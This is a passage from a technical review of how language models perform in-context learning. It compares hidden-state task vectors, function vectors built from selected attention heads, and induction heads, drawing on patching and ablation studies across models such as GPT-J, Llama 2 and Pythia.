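where $\bar h_t$ is the average state for task $t$ and $\text{var}_t$ is the average squared distance of its states from that average. They then added up the values for all pairs. The total is small when states from the same task lie close together and states from different tasks lie far apart. It fell through the early layers and then rose, and the layer with the lowest total was also the best one for extracting task vectors. From there on, reading an answer directly off the state became more and more accurate. An untrained model showed no such pattern, while Mamba, a model without attention heads, did. Like a probe,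 this measure shows only what a researcher could read from the states. Because its lowest point coincides with the peak in the patching experiment, though, it probably tracks information that the model uses.

The peak in the middle layers shows where the task information reaches the final arrow, but the model may have inferred the rule well before then. In Variengien and Winsor's experiment, the share of mixed answers jumped from almost none to the normal accuracy between layers 14 and 15. They doubt that a single layer could turn a question into a usable request, and suggest that the model does most of this processing over several layers at the question's tokens before attention moves the result to the last token. In a few-shot prompt, similar processing could happen at the label tokens.

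### Injecting a conflicting task

In the experiments so far, only the vector indicated the task. To test whether the model still relies on $\theta$ when it can also read demonstrations, Hendel and colleagues gave it demonstrations of one task and overwrote the state at the final arrow with the vector for another. For example, if the demonstrations show "next letter" and the vector encodes "to uppercase", the correct output for "c" is "d" under the demonstrated task and "C" under the vector's task.

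| Demonstrated task | Injected task | Accuracy on demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on injected task, after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund ("go" → "going") | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly performed the injected task, even though every layer after $L$ could still attend to the demonstrations of the other task. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on $\theta$ and largely ignores the demonstrations.

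The evidence is weaker for the lists than for the other two pairs. Overwriting the state supplies the new task but also deletes what the state held about the demonstrated one, and the model may then respond as it would to a bare query. Given a bare list, the seven models returned the first item between 30% and 96% of the time. This can't explain the uppercase and gerund results, because every model scored zero on bare queries for both tasks. The scores count only correct answers to the injected task, so it is also unclear whether the remaining 23% in the first row were answers to "next letter" or errors.

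Three pairs of tasks is a small sample, but Luo and colleagues ran a larger test with instructions and images. Each prompt set one task, and the injected vector came from an instruction for another, such as inventing a book title instead of a company name. They tested 1,000 such conflicts for each of three kinds of task and 148 for a fourth. The model performed the injected task in 36% to 65% of cases, depending on the kind, compared with 8% to 15% when nothing was injected. Adding the second instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, was less effective than injection for all four kinds. One hidden state can override a task stated in the prompt, but it often fails to on these more open-ended tasks.

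### What else the hidden state carries

Overwriting a whole state transfers everything in it, including whatever the model has picked up from the demonstrations about format and the kind of word to produce. The rise from 15% to 79% in LLaMA 13B therefore measures the combined effect of the rule, the format and the kind of output. A vector from a shuffled-label prompt would have helped separate these effects, since it would carry the format without the rule. Hendel and colleagues compared their vector only with the bare query and with intact demonstrations.

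On some tasks, knowing what kind of output to give is nearly enough to get the answer. A vector that encoded only "name a city" would probably turn "France →" into "Paris". Asking for the last item in a list is a better test of whether the vector encodes the rule, because the first and last items are the same kind of thing. LLaMA 7B gave the last item 3% of the time for a bare query and 100% of the time with the vector. The other six models gave it between 60% and 98% of the time with the vector. On this task, at least, the vector must encode some of the rule itself.

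The clustering of the vectors is weaker evidence. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. When plotted in two dimensions, the vectors for each task formed a distinct cluster. This suggests that the choice of demonstrations and dummy query has little effect on $\theta$. However, vectors that encoded only the kind of output would also cluster by task, as long as the outputs differed between tasks. In Luo and colleagues' version of the plot, vectors from text and image examples of the same task clustered together, but the vectors for a food's colour and its flavour were poorly separated.

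Another way to inspect $\theta$ is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the output of the last layer, and list the words with the highest scores. For LLaMA 13B, the list for "previous letter" included "alphabet" and "preceding", and the one for French to English included "English" and "translate". None of these words appeared in the prompts. GPT-J's lists gave example outputs rather than descriptions of the task, such as "getting", "working" and "playing" for the gerund task and "London", "Paris" and "Berlin" for the capitals task. Pythia 12B produced mostly single letters and short function words. Lists like GPT-J's fit the proposal in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) that a task vector is a weighted mixture of the demonstrations and works like one representative example.

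Much of the state may be dispensable. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, broke task vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then adjusted the feature weights to use as few features as possible. Across several Gemma models, they could drop 50–80% of the active features without weakening the vector's effect. Some of those features may never have been meaningful parts of the state, though. Kharlapenko and colleagues attribute some of the unneeded features to the fact that the vectors were averages over many prompts, which the autoencoder had not seen in training.

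Tikhonov and colleagues had a language model mark answers from 0 to 10, once for format and once for correctness. Answers produced with task vectors consistently scored higher for format than for correctness. The researchers suggest that a model may represent the need to choose one of several classes but not what the classes stand for. They could well be right, but their marking instructions guarantee much of the gap, because any class label earns a high format mark even if it is wrong.

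### Simple tasks and one-token answers

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. They tested only simple tasks with one-token answers, and they expect that harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector. They also do not explain how the model forms the vector or how the later layers use it.

The first two restrictions turned out to matter. Tikhonov and colleagues applied the method to 3,096 tasks, including rewriting, classification and analysis. The vector worked well on some, such as shortening "It's crucial to save water" to "Save water", as the demonstrations did. But when the model was asked to sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, with the vector it only repeated the three words in different orders, while with demonstrations it labelled each one. The average correctness score was below 3 out of 10 even at the best layer. Li and colleagues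 replicated the basic effect in Gemma V3 and Qwen3 but found tasks, such as counting, on which the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that the vector left the model near chance on a categorisation task.

Patching whole layers doesn't explain how the vector forms, partly because the patch moves the outputs of all the earlier heads and MLPs at the arrow together. Components may also divide the work less cleanly than layers do. Variengien and Winsor found that different heads in Pythia 2.8B fetched the answer for different inputs. One head helped name the city of a story only when that city was Cusco.

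## The head-level account: a few attention heads carry the task

Todd and colleagues tested the attention heads of several models one at a time to find out which ones carry the task. In GPT-J they found ten heads whose average outputs, added together, often make the model perform a task without demonstrations.

### Building a function vector

For each task $t$, such as antonyms, Todd and colleagues ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations each. They averaged what each head wrote at the final token:

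$$\bar a^{\,t}_{lj} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{lj}(p)$$

Here $a_{lj}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $l$ on prompt $p$, and $P_t$ is the set of prompts. Next they put this average in place of the head's output in a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$ and measured the head's indirect effect, $\text{IE}(a_{lj} \mid \tilde p)$, the rise in the probability of the correct answer. They did this for every head on 25 shuffled prompts per task. Averaging over the prompts of each task, and then over the set of tasks $T$, gives the average indirect effect:

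$$\text{AIE}(a_{lj}) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\text{IE}(a_{lj} \mid \tilde p)$$

For GPT-J, $T$ contained 18 tasks, so the search took about 200,000 patched runs (448 heads × 18 tasks × 25 prompts). The heads with the highest AIE form a set $\mathcal{A}$, the FV heads, and the function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{lj} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{lj}$$

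The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, so the vectors for antonyms and for French translation use the same ten heads and differ only in those heads' average outputs.

The researchers chose how many heads to include in $\mathcal{A}$. In GPT-J, accuracy stopped improving much after ten heads on most tasks, though a few tasks gained from more. For larger models they scaled the number up, to 20 of 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% in each case. Each head has only a small effect on its own. The strongest in GPT-J raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.053 on average, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B by about 0.037.

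The researchers added the function vector to the residual stream at the final token, about a third of the way through the model, after layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. It has almost no effect when added in the last third. Nine of GPT-J's ten heads are in layers 8 to 15 and one is in layer 24, so six come after layer 9. The function vector supplies the outputs of these six earlier than the model would normally produce them. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that nearby layers share roughly the same vector space. To check, they also added each head's average output at its own layer. With shuffled labels, this worked as well as the function vector on all six tasks they tested. With bare queries, it matched the function vector on most of the tasks, but did worse on French and better on the past tense.

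### Accuracy with shuffled labels and bare queries

The main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translation, the past tense and plurals. The researchers tested only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the scores measure how much of the model's few-shot ability the vector restores. The results changed little without this restriction.

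| Model | Added at the final token | Shuffled labels | Bare query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | averaged hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J | function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | nothing | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | nothing | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

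On 34 further tasks, GPT-J with the vector scored 80.4% when the prompt's labels were shuffled and 46.1% on bare queries. Llama 2 70B scored 93.0% and 74.2%. Many of these tasks ask the model to pick something out of the prompt, such as the fruit in a list of animals. The researchers had ranked the heads using only tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, so the same heads evidently also work for tasks that were not used to select them. In GPT-J, the vector did little for some other tasks, including synonyms, sentiment and naming an athlete's sport.

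The search method may explain part of the gap between the two columns. Shuffled-label prompts have the same format and kind of answer as correct ones, so heads that carry only this information score near zero and are left out of $\mathcal{A}$. Leaving them out doesn't matter with shuffled labels, because the model can still read the format from the prompt. A bare query provides much less of this information, and the ten selected heads may not supply what is missing.

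### Other formats and ordinary text

A vector that works only after "Q:" and "A:" might encode the prompt layout more than the task. Todd and colleagues therefore took vectors from prompts in that format and added them to prompts in 20 other formats. GPT-J's average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled labels and from 6.2% to 40.0% on bare queries. This is somewhat lower than in the original format, and accuracy varies widely between formats.

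They also put query words into ordinary English sentences and added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then generated. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within the next five tokens, or ten for capital cities, which is more lenient than requiring it to be the first token.

| Prompt | Task | GPT-J | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | antonym | 1.5% | 55.2% |
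| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | antonym | 2.4% | 52.7% |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | capital city | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| The word "x", means | plural | 0.0% | 82.9% |
| When I think of x, I usually | past tense | 0.7% | 16.1% |
| When I think of x, I usually | French | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The sentence in the second row calls for a synonym, but the model gives an antonym about half the time. It continued "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for" with "correct", for example. The vector can therefore override an explicit request, and it works without a list of examples around it. The scores also depend on the choice of sentence. The researchers tried the same five sentences on every task except capital cities, and "When I think of x, I usually" gave the lowest score on four of those five tasks but the second highest, 61.1%, on antonyms.

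When Todd and colleagues added the French vector, GPT-J sometimes wrote the rest of the passage in French. They take this as a sign that the vector captures more than word-by-word translation. They may be right, but they added the vector again at every generated token, which would push each new word towards French in any case.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors encode tasks in separable parts, it should be possible to build a vector for a new task by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item ("Italy"), copying the last item ("France") and giving the capital of the first item ("Rome"). They then combined them into a vector for the capital of the last item ("Paris"):

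$$v^{*}_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

The difference between the first and third vectors on the right should mean "last instead of first". The test covered eight such combinations, and for each one the researchers also extracted a function vector directly from demonstrations of the combined task. Some of the results were:

| Operation on the last item | Model | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
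|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | GPT-J | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capital city | Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Capital city | Llama 2 70B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Capitalise first letter | GPT-J | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Antonym | GPT-J | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| French | GPT-J | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| French | Llama 2 70B | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In GPT-J, the composed vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight combinations and beat a prompt with ten demonstrations on three. In Llama 2 70B, it was never worse than the extracted vector and at most eight points better. French in that model is a poor test of the arithmetic because the extracted vector itself fails. The arithmetic fails more clearly on capital cities in Llama 2 13B, where a single vector for the task works fairly well but the sum doesn't reproduce it.

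Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works here because choosing a word from the context and transforming it are separate operations in the model. All eight combinations pair one such choice with one transformation, so the results don't show whether two transformations, such as translating a word and making it plural, would also combine.

### Adding a state and overwriting it

In the first results table, the function vector scores 48 points higher than the averaged hidden state on bare queries. This comparison doesn't test the method used by Hendel and colleagues, who overwrote the state instead of adding to it, took the state from one prompt instead of averaging over many, and chose the best layer for each model. Todd and colleagues apparently added their averaged state at layer 9, where function vectors do well. In an earlier test on antonyms alone, adding it at layer 12 gave 24.3%.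 Adding is also less of a handicap for a function vector, which contains neither the token's embedding nor any MLP outputs and so duplicates less of the existing state.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested function vectors and hidden-state task vectors on the same tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. The tasks included producing antonyms, finding the negating word in a sentence, and marking the part of the sentence that the word negates. For finding the negating word, function vectors worked best in the middle layers and hidden-state task vectors in late layers, with accuracy of around 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Marking the negated part was harder. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 50%, and hidden-state task vectors generally did better than function vectors.

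Yanaka and Yamamoto offer two explanations for the advantage of hidden-state vectors in late layers. The full state may contain more abstract information than a few heads provide, or the method of insertion may matter, since overwriting a late state can undo what the model has already computed and adding a vector cannot. Their experiment can't separate the two because it changes both the source of the vector and the way it is inserted. The result for the negating word also has a simpler possible explanation. The only possible answers were "not", "no" and "n't", so a state copied from a late layer could carry the answer to its own prompt, which would often be right for the new prompt too.

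*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods more widely, on 15 tasks in GPT-J. Averaging the paper's scores over the tasks gives 24.5% for function vectors and 26.3% for hidden-state vectors on bare queries, compared with 3.2% for the model alone. With five shuffled-label demonstrations, the averages are 53.3% and 53.4%, compared with 42.5% for the model alone. The methods differ by less than 2 points in both settings, so the earlier 48-point gap does not appear here.

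This comparison isn't fully matched either. Saglam and colleagues put the query after "Q:", then a line break, then "A:". They treated the line break as the separator and took the hidden-state vector from it, whereas Hendel and colleagues took theirs from the final token. Saglam and colleagues also describe the earlier methods as adding vectors to a layer, so they may not have overwritten the state. The near-tie is still better evidence than the 9.5%, but a clean test would try both adding and overwriting with each kind of vector at each layer, and neither study did that.

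The layers at which patching and function vectors work suggest how the two accounts fit together. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports, for several models, the layers at which activation patching first recovers half of the correct answers and the layers at which function vectors work best. In the base version of Llama, patching reaches that level at layers 12 to 18, and the best layer for function vectors averages 11.4. For Mistral the figures are 14 to 22 and 13.2, and for Gemma 22 to 36 and 21.3. Patching begins to work slightly later in each case, as expected if heads write the task into the state over several layers and a function vector supplies their combined output at once. The instruction-tuned version of Llama does not fit this explanation well, because patching reaches that level at layers 24 to 32, while function vectors work best around layer 11.5.

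### Heads that work only together

The AIE measures the effect of patching one head while all the others keep their outputs from the shuffled prompt. It therefore misses heads that only have an effect together, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an AND gate, so a ranking of heads by AIE can be wrong.

The ten heads that score highest when tested one at a time are not necessarily the best set of ten. Suppose heads C and D each raise the probability of "dirty" by 0.01 alone but by 0.30 together, while head E raises it by 0.05. A search that tests one head at a time will rank E above C and D and may leave both out. If heads A and B write the same information and each scores 0.05 alone, the search will also select both, even though the second adds nothing.

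*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) makes the general point that an explanation can fit every result from patching single sites and still be wrong about what happens when two heads change together. GPT-J has about 100,000 pairs of heads, which is few enough to test, but it has roughly $8 \times 10^{19}$ sets of ten, which is too many.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds that most heads have an AIE near zero and only a few have a measurable effect. The same heads ranked highest when the researchers patched from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, so the ranking does not depend on a single format. But heads C and D would also score near zero in both formats. The scores therefore show that few heads are influential alone, but more heads may take part in the task.

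Some heads also work against each other. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found both "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it, among candidate FV heads in three Pythia models. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. Support and suppression can nearly cancel across a group of heads, so individual heads may affect the answer even when the group's total effect is small.

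### General heads and specialists

Averaging over tasks introduces a different bias, against heads whose effect depends on the task. Suppose one head raises the probability of the right answer by 0.04 on all 18 of GPT-J's tasks, and another raises it by 0.50 on antonyms and has no effect on the other 17. The first head has an AIE of 0.04 and the second has an AIE of 0.50/18, or about 0.028, so the second ranks lower even though it matters far more for antonyms. A head that helps on one task and suppresses the answer on another can average out to zero, and Wang found components whose role changes with the task in this way.

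The procedure therefore favours general heads, which partly explains the finding that the same few heads serve many tasks. But the strongest heads were also fairly consistent when Todd and colleagues plotted the effects for each task separately. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, repeated the search in GPT-J one task at a time. Of the ten published heads, seven were in their top ten for antonyms, eight for capital cities and seven for the past tense. So the bias changes two or three of the top ten heads per task in this model, at least on these simple tasks.

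Researchers can avoid it by choosing heads separately for each task, as *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) does for spatial and other relations between objects in images. In that study, accuracy rose quickly as more heads were added to the vector, peaked at 6 to 12 heads and then fell, which the study attributes to noise from less informative heads. However, ranking heads separately for each task relies on fewer prompts, and some tasks give a weak signal. Adler and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B still gives the right antonym an average probability of 0.35 when the labels are wrong. Heads therefore have less room to raise that probability, and the ranking is noisier than for translation, where the starting probability is 0.04.

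### Ranking heads by how unusual their output is

Adler and colleagues select heads without patching. Over a large body of ordinary text, they measure how much attention a head usually pays from one kind of token to another and what it usually moves. From these averages they calculate the output to expect from the head at a colon, $\hat z_{lj}$. They then compare this with what the head writes, on average, at the final colon of few-shot prompts for a task:

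$$r_{lj} = \bar a^{\,t}_{lj} - \hat z_{lj}$$

The heads with the longest $r_{lj}$ are those whose behaviour on the task differs most from usual. Once the text averages have been computed, the method needs one run per prompt and no shuffled labels, whereas searching by AIE in GPT-J takes 448 patched runs for every shuffled prompt.

The deviation $r_{lj}$ can also replace the raw average $\bar a^{\,t}_{lj}$ in the sum that makes the vector, so there are four ways to combine a choice of heads with a choice of content. Adler and colleagues tested all four in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, using ten heads each time and 120 bare queries per task:

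| Task | AIE heads, raw average | AIE heads, deviation | Deviation-ranked heads, raw average | Deviation-ranked heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital city | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

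Ranking heads by AIE works better for capitals and currencies, while ranking them by deviation works better for French. With AIE heads, building the vector from the deviation instead of the raw average helps on every task except capitals, where it makes no difference. The part of a head's output that it would produce at any colon is evidently of little use in the vector and can hurt performance.

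The two sets share only two or three heads out of ten. The heads with the highest AIE are in layers 12 to 15, while those selected by deviation are mostly in layers 6 to 9. Yet either set can make the model produce antonyms about 80% of the time. So no single set of heads carries the antonym task in this model, though the earlier heads may work partly by influencing the later ones.

In GPT-J the two rankings agree more, sharing four to seven heads, and accuracy is about the same with either. The heads published by Todd and colleagues scored 0.86 on antonyms, 0.76 on capitals and 1.00 on the past tense, and the deviation-ranked heads scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.97. Ten random heads scored between 0.00 and 0.01. In GPT-J, the new ranking therefore saved computing time but did not improve accuracy.

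How the vector is inserted affects accuracy as much as which heads it comes from. When Adler and colleagues added each head's contribution at its own layer in Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy across all the combinations rose from 0.44 to 0.57, and the deviation-ranked heads reached 0.71 on French. Some of the low scores in the table are therefore due to combining the outputs of several layers into a single vector. The choice of layers made little difference in GPT-J, so the single-vector method may suit some models better than others.

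### Learning a weight for each head

A function vector gives ten heads a weight of 1 and the other 438 a weight of 0. Saglam and colleagues let the weights vary and trained them. In each layer $l$ they form a separate vector from all the heads in that layer:

$$v^t_l = \sum_j \omega_{lj}\,\bar a^{\,t}_{lj}$$

The method adds each $v^t_l$ at its own layer while GPT-J processes shuffled-label prompts, and adjusts the 448 head weights $\omega_{lj}$ by gradient descent to make the correct answer more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training changes all the head weights together, so the method can use heads that work only in combination. Because training runs separately for each task, it can also use heads that serve a single task.

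Across the 15 tasks in GPT-J, the learned vectors averaged 41.2% on bare queries, compared with 24.5% for function vectors. With shuffled labels, the averages were 65.6% and 53.3%. The learned vectors scored highest in 29 of 30 comparisons with function vectors and three other methods. The exception was picking a place name out of a sentence, where the learned vector scored 27.3% and the function vector 37.9%. On bare queries, the score for matching products to companies was 66.4% with the learned vector and 29.3% with the function vector.

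How much of this gain comes from weighting the heads better is unclear, because the learned method also inserts a vector at every layer, while the function vector method uses only one layer. In-context vectors, another method in the comparison, also inserts a vector at every layer but learns no head weights. It averages 31.1% on bare queries, 6.6 points above function vectors, so part of the learned method's advantage probably comes from inserting vectors at more layers.

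The learned weights are also weak evidence of where the task is encoded. Saglam and colleagues found that they fell between −3 and 3 with no meaningful pattern. A negative weight subtracts a head's output, which might offset a canceller, but training could equally exploit a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary few-shot prompts. The method also needs a lot of training, with 10,000 samples per task and about 120,000 steps.

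They also tested function vectors on a much smaller network, a 96-head version of GPT-2 that had learned to infer numerical functions from examples. Ten heads were too few. Function vectors worked best with about 35, more than a third of its heads, and even then they gave only some benefit on linear functions.

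## Which attention heads few-shot accuracy depends on

If a function vector works, a few heads are sufficient for the task, but they may not be necessary. To test whether they are, researchers ablate these function vector (FV) heads in ordinary few-shot prompts and measure how far accuracy falls. They usually compare FV heads with induction heads, which were the leading explanation of in-context learning before function vectors.

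### Induction heads and the loss-based measure

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict it. The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that records the preceding token at each position. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large language models.

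In the antonym prompt, literal copying gives the wrong answer. The last token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows come before "cold" and "small", so an induction head would promote those words instead of "dirty". The hypothesis therefore relies on looser induction, in which the head matches something similar to A and predicts something similar to B. Olsson and colleagues found examples of this in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the corresponding words when the model read the same sentence in English, French and German.

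They did not measure in-context learning by few-shot accuracy. Instead, they used the model's loss on ordinary text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. They compared the average loss at the 50th token with that at the 500th:

$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A large $D$ means that the extra context helps the model a lot. Olsson and colleagues, who subtracted in the opposite order, preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate particular behaviours. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign and named the measure the token-loss difference.

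In their models, $D$ rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short stretch of training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same stretch. $D$ never rose sharply in one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form them, $D$ rose sharply in those models too.

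Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of $D$. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their large models, and they call the evidence there correlational.

### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. To score induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. The score of head $a$ is

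$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

where $\alpha(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ is the attention that the head pays from the second copy of a token to the token that followed the first copy. They averaged this over 1,000 sequences and divided by the head's total attention, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Their FV score is the average indirect effect. They took the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the FV heads.

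In seven of the 12 models, the groups of FV heads and induction heads did not overlap. In the other five, they shared 5% to 15% of their heads. A model with 1,024 heads has about 20 in each group, so a 5% overlap is one head. FV and induction scores are still correlated. In most models, FV heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high for their FV scores.

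Because of this correlation, Yin and Steinhardt ran the ablations both with and without sparing heads in the top 2% on the other score. They used 26 tasks to find the FV heads and measured accuracy on 19 others, including four in which the model had to track which property belonged to which entity.

Removing FV heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two had similar effects. Removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random heads, but in models with more than a billion parameters, this extra harm disappeared when the researchers kept the top FV heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The harm from removing induction heads apparently came mostly from losing heads that served both functions.

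A model's FV scores do not predict how much it depends on its FV heads. The scores are very low in Llama 2 7B and do not rise with model size, although ablating the heads has a larger effect in larger models. The two measures can differ because the score measures whether one head is sufficient, while ablation tests whether the whole group is necessary.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on models they had trained themselves. Of their models with about 3 billion parameters, one had a conventional design, another grew from four layers to 36 as the researchers duplicated layers during training, and a third ran one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. But removing larger numbers of induction heads hurt the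 grown and looped models more than the conventional one. A model's reliance on induction heads may therefore depend on how it gained its depth, though the researchers trained only one model of each type at each size.

### Why the two measures disagree

The result reverses for the token-loss difference, $D$. Removing induction heads reduced $D$ more than removing FV heads did in all but the smallest of Yin and Steinhardt's models, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal.

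Arithmetic explains much of it. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by $\delta_{50}$ at token 50 and by $\delta_{500}$ at token 500. The new difference is

$$D' = (L_{50} + \delta_{50}) - (L_{500} + \delta_{500}) = D - (\delta_{500} - \delta_{50})$$

Damage that is equal at both positions cancels out. With invented numbers:

| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Fall in $D$ |
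|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Induction heads | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Here the model needs its FV heads more at both positions, yet $D$ points to the induction heads.

Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of the heads and measured the rise in loss at each position. The rise from removing FV heads appeared early in the text and then mostly levelled off, while the rise from removing induction heads kept growing. This growth is expected if induction heads copy, since a longer text contains more names and phrases to repeat. In the conventional model, removing FV heads raised loss more even late in the text, but in the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually had the larger effect.

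$D$ can also fall while few-shot performance improves. This happened as Kapl and colleagues trained their models, because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones. Olsson and colleagues had already warned that new mechanisms could form while $D$ stayed constant, since the loss at token 50 keeps falling and the same further reduction is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point.

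### From induction head to FV head during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, close to the window Olsson and colleagues had identified. FV heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Many heads that finished as FV heads had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction, although induction heads form much earlier, which leaves less opportunity for that change.

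Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, well before FV heads appeared. The early gains must therefore depend on something other than strong FV heads, and induction heads are the obvious candidate.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction gives the model a simple way to use context, from which training develops the more effective FV mechanism. They also conjecture that FV heads perform more abstract computations. The first account doesn't explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt consider another possibility, that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism and that their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. As evidence against it, they point out that removing FV heads still hurts accuracy when they keep those in the top 2% by induction score. But this doesn't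 rule out a mixture, because a typical FV head ranks just below that cutoff and may still perform some induction.

Heads often lose the induction pattern in any case. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked heads through training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Of the heads that were in the induction circuit either when it formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both times. Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token, and ablation showed that the model no longer needed them for copying. Others began to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the model still relied on these heads. Xu did not measure FV scores, so it is unclear how many of the heads that dropped out also came to carry task information.

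### Whether the comparison favours FV heads

Researchers select FV heads by their effect on answers and induction heads by where they attend in random text. A test of few-shot accuracy is much more like the method for selecting FV heads, so it may favour them.

The held-out tasks partly answer this objection, because they show that the FV heads also matter for tasks other than the 26 used to find them. But the selection and test prompts have the same form, ten demonstrations and a query, and a random split can put closely related tasks on both sides. Kapl and colleagues, for example, tested their models on English-to-German translation after apparently scoring the heads on English-to-French. While FV heads have the larger effect on few-shot accuracy, induction heads have the larger effect on the token-loss difference, which has the opposite bias because repeated text contributes to it and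 the induction score measures attention in repeated text.

Sparing the top heads on the other score also biases the comparison between induction heads and FV heads. When researchers spare the top FV heads, they exclude from the induction group the heads with the largest known effects on few-shot answers, so the remaining induction heads should matter less almost by construction. However, induction heads generally have higher FV scores than most heads, and removing the remaining ones still lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads. The bias also doesn't undermine the main positive result, that models lose accuracy without their FV heads even when they keep their best induction heads.

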